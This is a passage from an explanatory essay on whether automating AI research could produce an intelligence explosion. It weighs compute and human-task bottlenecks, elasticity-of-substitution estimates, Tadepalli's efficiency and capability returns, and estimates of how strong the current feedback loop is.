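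Real research cannot do this, because some steps depend on the results of others and chips run at a limited speed. In *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (2026), Trammell develops a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, which would slow the acceleration even if r stayed above 1. How soon AI research would reach that limit is unknown. Progress might become ten times as fast before then, or it might never get that fast.

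One reply is that automated researchers can also think faster. Forethought considers replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. In its model, having 30 times as many researchers speeds up software progress only 2.8 times, because they duplicate work and share a fixed amount of compute. Having researchers think 30 times as fast speeds it up 5.5 times, because a single fast researcher can carry out steps in order without duplicating anyone's work. Together, the two effects speed up progress about 15 times. But a fast thinker still has to wait for slow experiments and training runs, which limits the gain from thinking faster.

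Ord's work on the dynamics of intelligence explosions also considers the time between rounds of research. The equation assumes that each improvement immediately enlarges the workforce. In practice, many improvements help only after a developer trains a new model, and a large training run can take three months or more. In the 17-month example, each doubling from the third onwards takes less than three months.

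If the automated researchers keep making discoveries with the same λ and β but benefit from them only every three months, when a new model is ready, software takes about 27 months instead of 17 to improve 370-fold. It would take longer still if new models came every six months. Progress still accelerates, because each new model is a larger advance than the last, but it no longer becomes infinite in a finite time.

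Developers could shorten the rounds by using some of their efficiency gains to finish training sooner. Eth and Davidson give the example of a 30-fold gain in training efficiency, which could cut a two-month run to about 20 days and still leave a tenfold gain for making the model more capable. If each run is shorter than the last, training time delays the acceleration but does not stop it. However, each model would improve less, because efficiency gains used to save time cannot also be used to make the model more capable.

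## How human-only tasks and the need for experiments limit automated research

Estimates of r treat research effort as a single quantity that grows with the automated workforce. But an AI company also needs chips to test its researchers' ideas and people to do the work that AI cannot. If the automated workforce grows a thousandfold while the number of chips or human staff stays fixed, research effort might grow almost as much or hardly at all.

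### When one input stays fixed

Economists often describe two inputs that partly replace each other with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution, σ. For research compute K and research labour L, it gives research effort F as:

F = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimising company will use σ% more compute per researcher. The table shows how research effort changes when labour grows and compute stays fixed, with equal weights on the two.

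| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 10,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 11 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 | No limit |

If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of compute limits how far research effort can grow, but the limit can still be high. At σ = 0.8, effort can grow up to sixteenfold.

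In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) combine this formula with the Jones equation and assume that AI can fully replace human researchers. If σ is above 1, a software-driven explosion still requires r above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r must exceed 1/(1−γ), which is 2 with equal weights, because only the labour part of research effort is growing. If σ is below 1, effort stops growing, so progress can explode only if each discovery makes the next proportional improvement easier to find. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, since a fixed staff of human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI.

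### Two opposite estimates from four companies

To estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers in that time. If companies responded by using far more compute per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes.

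The baseline version treats all research compute alike. The alternative counts how many experiments a company could afford at nearly the size of a frontier training run (one of the largest at the time), so the relevant price is that of one such experiment. If compute becomes half as expensive but frontier runs use ten times as much of it, a frontier-sized experiment costs five times as much. Such experiments became more expensive relative to researchers, yet companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute, which suggests that researchers could not replace the experiments.

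The table gives the estimates of σ, with standard errors in brackets.

| Data | Baseline | Frontier-sized experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.583 (0.341) | −0.103 (0.176) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.486 (0.672) | −0.769 (0.464) |
| DeepMind only | 2.297 (0.556) | −0.007 (0.281) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.893 (0.103) | −0.127 (0.116) |

An elasticity of substitution cannot be negative in this model, but the estimate of −0.103 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all. The baseline estimate suggests that compute would not prevent an explosion, while the alternative suggests that it would.

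The two estimates differ because Whitfill and Wu made different assumptions about what an experiment requires, and they say it is not obvious which assumption is right. Random error does not explain the disagreement. Monte Carlo simulations raise the main standard errors to 0.657 and 0.419, and the estimates still fall on opposite sides of 1. The baseline estimate is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but a different price calculation lowers the estimate to 0.893, which would put a ceiling on research effort.

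The data cannot show which version is better. They cover only four companies. Chips became cheaper, training runs grew and salaries rose over much the same years, so the effects are hard to separate. Many of the salary figures come from job advertisements and websites such as Glassdoor, and the headcounts include staff who do no research.

The data on research compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu had one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. They therefore assume that every company could always run the same number of frontier-sized experiments. With training compute included in the regression, the second estimate depends on how staff numbers varied with prices. Epoch AI estimates that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments, which suggests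 a very different ratio, though the two sources may define research compute differently. A constant error in the ratio would not affect σ, but a ratio that changed over time could distort both estimates.

AI companies could produce much better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute. That would be expensive, but varying AI labour instead of human labour could save money. A company could also ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

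### Whether small experiments can replace large ones

Companies need fewer frontier-sized experiments if smaller ones predict the results. Whitfill and Wu represent this with a multiplier. If a run with a thousandth of the compute is just as informative, a company can run a thousand experiments with the compute it would have used for one. A fixed multiplier raises the ceiling on research effort but does not remove it. The ceiling keeps rising only if researchers keep getting better at predicting large runs from small ones, which AI could help them do.

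Scaling laws show that such predictions can work, although those of Gadre and colleagues depended on including fairly large runs. A researcher who only wants to know which of two methods is better can tolerate errors that affect both equally, but the ranking may change with scale. Suppose one method starts with a loss of 1.0 and halves it with each thousandfold increase in compute, while another starts at 1.2 and divides it by 2.3. After one thousandfold increase, the losses are 0.50 and 0.52, so the first method is still ahead. After another, they are 0.25 and 0.23, and the second is ahead. Tests at several sizes could reveal that the second method is catching up, but only if results vary little between repeated runs.

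Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and that more research might improve these methods. More labour can also save compute, because researchers can design experiments more carefully and drop weak ideas before testing them. The need for large experiments therefore probably lies between Whitfill and Wu's two versions, but this does not show whether σ is above or below 1.

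### Tasks that only people can do

Human labour can also be a bottleneck. The Jones equation treats researchers as interchangeable, which implies that a large enough group of first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and divides research into tasks instead.

In Tadepalli's model, capability, α, is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much research output a unit of compute produces on those tasks. Multiplying efficiency by the fixed stock of chips used to run AI researchers gives the amount of AI labour, measured in human researchers. The company assigns people and AI to tasks to get the most research done. The results of the tasks combine with an elasticity of substitution σ, which now describes how far extra work on one task can make up for too little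 on another.

Because some tasks still need people, research output has a ceiling even with unlimited AI labour:

ceiling = L / (1−α)^(1/(1−σ))

L is the output of the human staff working without AI. If AI can do 80% of the tasks, the staff can put five times as much work into each of the remaining 20%. When σ is 0, extra AI work cannot compensate for a shortage of human work, so total output can rise only fivefold, as in Amdahl's law. At Tadepalli's central value of σ = 0.61, it partly compensates, and the ceiling is 5^(1/0.39), or about 62 times the human-only output.

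The ceiling of 62 assumes unlimited AI labour. The last column of the table shows output when the company has only 100 times as much AI labour as human labour.

| Share of tasks AI can do | σ = 0, unlimited AI labour | σ = 0.61, unlimited AI labour | σ = 0.61, 100 times as much AI labour as human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5.9 | 5.5 |
| 80% | 5 | 62 | 33 |
| 90% | 10 | 370 | 68 |
| 99% | 100 | 130,000 | 101 |

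With half the tasks automated, the company is already close to the ceiling set by human tasks, so more AI labour would barely help. At 99%, human tasks hardly limit it, but its output is still limited by its 101 units of labour. Crowding also reduces the effect on progress. If λ is 0.5 in the Jones equation, 62 times the output makes progress only about eight times as fast.

### Why capability and efficiency both have to improve

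Efficiency gains increase the number of AI researchers that the same chips can support, which Tadepalli compares to population growth. If efficiency improves but capability doesn't, AI does more work on tasks it can already do, and the tasks only humans can do slow the rest of the research. Capability gains alone let AI take on more tasks, but the company then has to spread the same amount of AI labour across them.

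Each kind of improvement has its own version of r. Suppose a 1% improvement in AI technology raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the human-only share of tasks by μ%. With λ for crowding and β for how much harder ideas become to find, the returns are:

efficiency returns = λη / β

capability returns = λμ / ((1−σ)β)

Efficiency returns measure how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles, and capability returns measure how many times the ceiling on research output doubles. Self-sustaining acceleration requires both to be above 1, and the lower of the two determines the long-run course of progress.

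Tadepalli estimates these returns from growth rates, expressed so that 0.69 a year is a doubling. For efficiency, he combines four estimates into a rate of 0.92, or about 2.5-fold a year. He gives half the weight to an estimate based on the falling price of running open models, adjusted for better hardware. He splits the rest between two estimates of training efficiency and one of the language-model gains that don't depend on the size of the training run. Staff at leading AI companies grew at a rate of 0.86, so efficiency returns are 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

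For capability, he starts with METR's time horizon, which has grown at a rate of 1.93 since 2023. He counts only 46% of this, the share that Whitfill and colleagues attributed to algorithms, since compute stays fixed in a software-driven explosion. To convert longer horizons into newly automated tasks, he fits a Pareto distribution to the lengths of METR's tasks. Its exponent is 1.31, so each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. Together these give:

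capability returns = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

Tadepalli then drew 200,000 random combinations of inputs from ranges based on the published evidence.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

The 49% is the share of draws that meet both conditions, so it depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose for the inputs. He says it is not the probability of an explosion. The data are noisy and come from past AI development, when people did most of the research.

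He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, because its returns are the lower of the two in 80% of draws. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress meet both conditions, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The four estimates of efficiency progress he combined range from about 9% a year to 3.2-fold a year, so measuring it better would reduce the uncertainty more than better data on all the other inputs combined.

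### How much the result depends on the assumptions

The next table recalculates both returns with different inputs, all from within Tadepalli's ranges or his list of sources.

| Change | Efficiency returns | Capability returns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.07 | 3.45 |
| Use only the estimate from the price of running models | 1.36 | 3.45 |
| Count experiment compute as a research input | 0.80 | 2.58 |
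| Fit the Pareto distribution to tasks over one hour instead of four | 1.07 | 1.37 |
| No substitution between tasks | 1.07 | 1.35 |
| Both of the last two changes | 1.07 | 0.53 |

The Pareto exponent was fitted to only 15 of the 96 tasks, those that took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. Including tasks over one hour adds 12 more and lowers the exponent from 1.31 to 0.52, so each doubling of the horizon automates about 30% of the remaining work instead of 60%. Long tasks are also underrepresented, because METR has measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If many long tasks are missing, the true exponent is probably lower than the fitted one.

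METR's tasks may not resemble AI research closely enough for this purpose. In Tadepalli's sample, tasks over four hours make up 74% of the working time. If the fitted curve continued beyond four hours, only about 12% of the work would be in tasks longer than 16 hours. A model with a 16-hour horizon, which Claude Mythos Preview had reached by March 2026, could then do 88% of AI research. Anthropic reported that in August 2026, AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision. The two figures measure different things, and Tadepalli's calculation uses only the rate at which the remaining share shrinks. But the gap suggests that much real research takes longer than METR's tasks or is harder in other ways.

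Tadepalli also assumes that a task's difficulty depends only on its length, so AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. But choosing a research direction may take an afternoon and still be harder for AI than a week of programming.

The model assumes constant elasticities, so each 1% improvement in AI technology always removes the same fraction of the remaining human-only work. This assumption matters more as automation advances. If 5% of the work could never be automated, the ceiling would stop rising at 20 times human-only output with no substitution between tasks, or about 2,200 times with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61. Progress could speed up enormously before then, but the acceleration would eventually end. Efficiency gains also cannot continue at the same rate forever.

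Other simplifications may make an explosion look less likely than it is. If AI becomes better than any person at choosing research directions, the model counts this only as greater efficiency at that task. The share of automated tasks also never reaches 100% in the model, although full automation would remove the human bottleneck.

The model's most important omission is experiment compute. The model uses compute only to run AI researchers, who never have to wait for chips to test their ideas. Counting experiment compute as a research input, as in the third row of the table, makes research inputs grow faster and brings efficiency returns below 1. But this adjustment accounts for experiments only in the past growth of inputs. If researchers cannot substitute for experiments, as in Whitfill and Wu's alternative estimate, a fixed supply of experiment compute would stop the acceleration even in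 draws that meet both of Tadepalli's conditions.

### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the current feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. They multiply three quantities: the returns to research, the effect of AI capability on research effort, and the effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability. The feedback sustains itself only if the product is above 1.

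Historical data suggest that tripling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of capability, by about 7 points. If each point makes research about 15% more productive, research effort also roughly triples. With returns to research of 1, the central value in this analysis, that is just enough to triple efficiency again.

To compare this threshold with recent experience, Cunningham and colleagues look at the 16-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Early studies had not established that AI made engineers more productive, but Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold gain. That is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Even at face value, it gives the feedback loop a strength of about 0.56, where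 1 is self-sustaining. Redwood Research guessed that the true gain behind the same report was 1.55 times, which would give a strength of about 0.18, within Naam's range of 0.1 to 0.2.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger. The 9% is an average over a range that begins with models of little use to researchers, so the newest models may add more than 9% per point. At the threshold for self-sustaining feedback, research productivity would double about every 4.5 points, or every three to four months at the index's recent rate of increase. Anthropic employees' estimates of their own productivity doubled within a few months in 2026, but those polls are weak evidence.

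The threshold depends on an uncertain assumption that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. At the highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, tenfold a year, the threshold falls to about 7% per point and the reported fourfold gain would be enough. At the lowest estimate, 1.5-fold a year, it rises to about 42%. Two of the paper's co-authors call the calibration "very loose" in a research note published by METR (2026). They say the most uncertain link is the extent to which better models speed up algorithmic progress, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

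Companies' spending could provide a check that does not rely on staff surveys. Older research on the trade-off between training and running models implies that one index point is worth roughly 15% to 30% more AI labour. If a company spends efficiently, the effect on its total research effort is that percentage times the share of its research budget spent on running AI researchers. For total effort to rise 15% per point, that share would have to be at least half. Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still low but have no data on it. Coding inference's share of OpenAI's research compute rose 100-fold, which shows how fast spending can shift but not how large the share has become.

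Even if feedback becomes self-sustaining, it may not stay that way. Cunningham and colleagues describe a model that depends on two algorithms, only one of which AI can improve. If each initially uses half the compute, making the improvable one a hundred times more efficient cuts total compute by just under half, and further gains there hardly help. Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. If low-level code already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, AI can at most double its speed. Progress may therefore come in spurts, especially since AI will probably be most useful for improvements that are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and less useful for redesigning the model.

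This assessment is compatible with Tadepalli's calibration. Cunningham and colleagues ask how much the next improvement in AI speeds up research today, when people still do much of the work. Tadepalli's conditions concern the long run, as AI takes over a growing share of tasks. The feedback can be too weak to sustain itself now and still become self-sustaining later, if both kinds of improvement continue fast enough.

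### Feedback through hardware and the wider economy

A chip shortage need not be permanent if AI also helps make more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which progress in one helps the others. For example, better software could speed up chip design, and better chips would let companies run more automated researchers. Higher economic output also pays for further research.

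In a simulation of one growth model, fully automating software research and 5% of research in other sectors produces a singularity, meaning infinite growth in a finite time, within six years. A World Commerce Review column about the model, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, puts the threshold for explosive growth at 13% of tasks.

The threshold is so low because the calculation sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at exactly 1. At that value, a thousandfold increase in AI work on 13% of the tasks multiplies output by about 2.5, and each further thousandfold increase does the same. At Tadepalli's elasticity of 0.61, no amount of AI work on 13% of the tasks could raise output by more than about 43%.

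Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important and also study a version that includes them. As AI labour becomes abundant, each further increase adds less to output, but new tasks can be automated fast enough to offset this. In Tadepalli's baseline for AI research, the human-only share of the work would have to shrink by about 28% a year, and he estimates that software progress alone has been shrinking it by about 69% a year. That estimate relies on the uncertain Pareto fit, and nobody has a comparable estimate for chip manufacturing or the wider economy.

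AI companies already use revenue from better models to buy more chips. This could eventually relieve a shortage of compute for experiments, but only as fast as manufacturers can build factories and data centres. If a software-driven acceleration ran out of experiment compute within a year, getting enough additional chips would probably take several more years.
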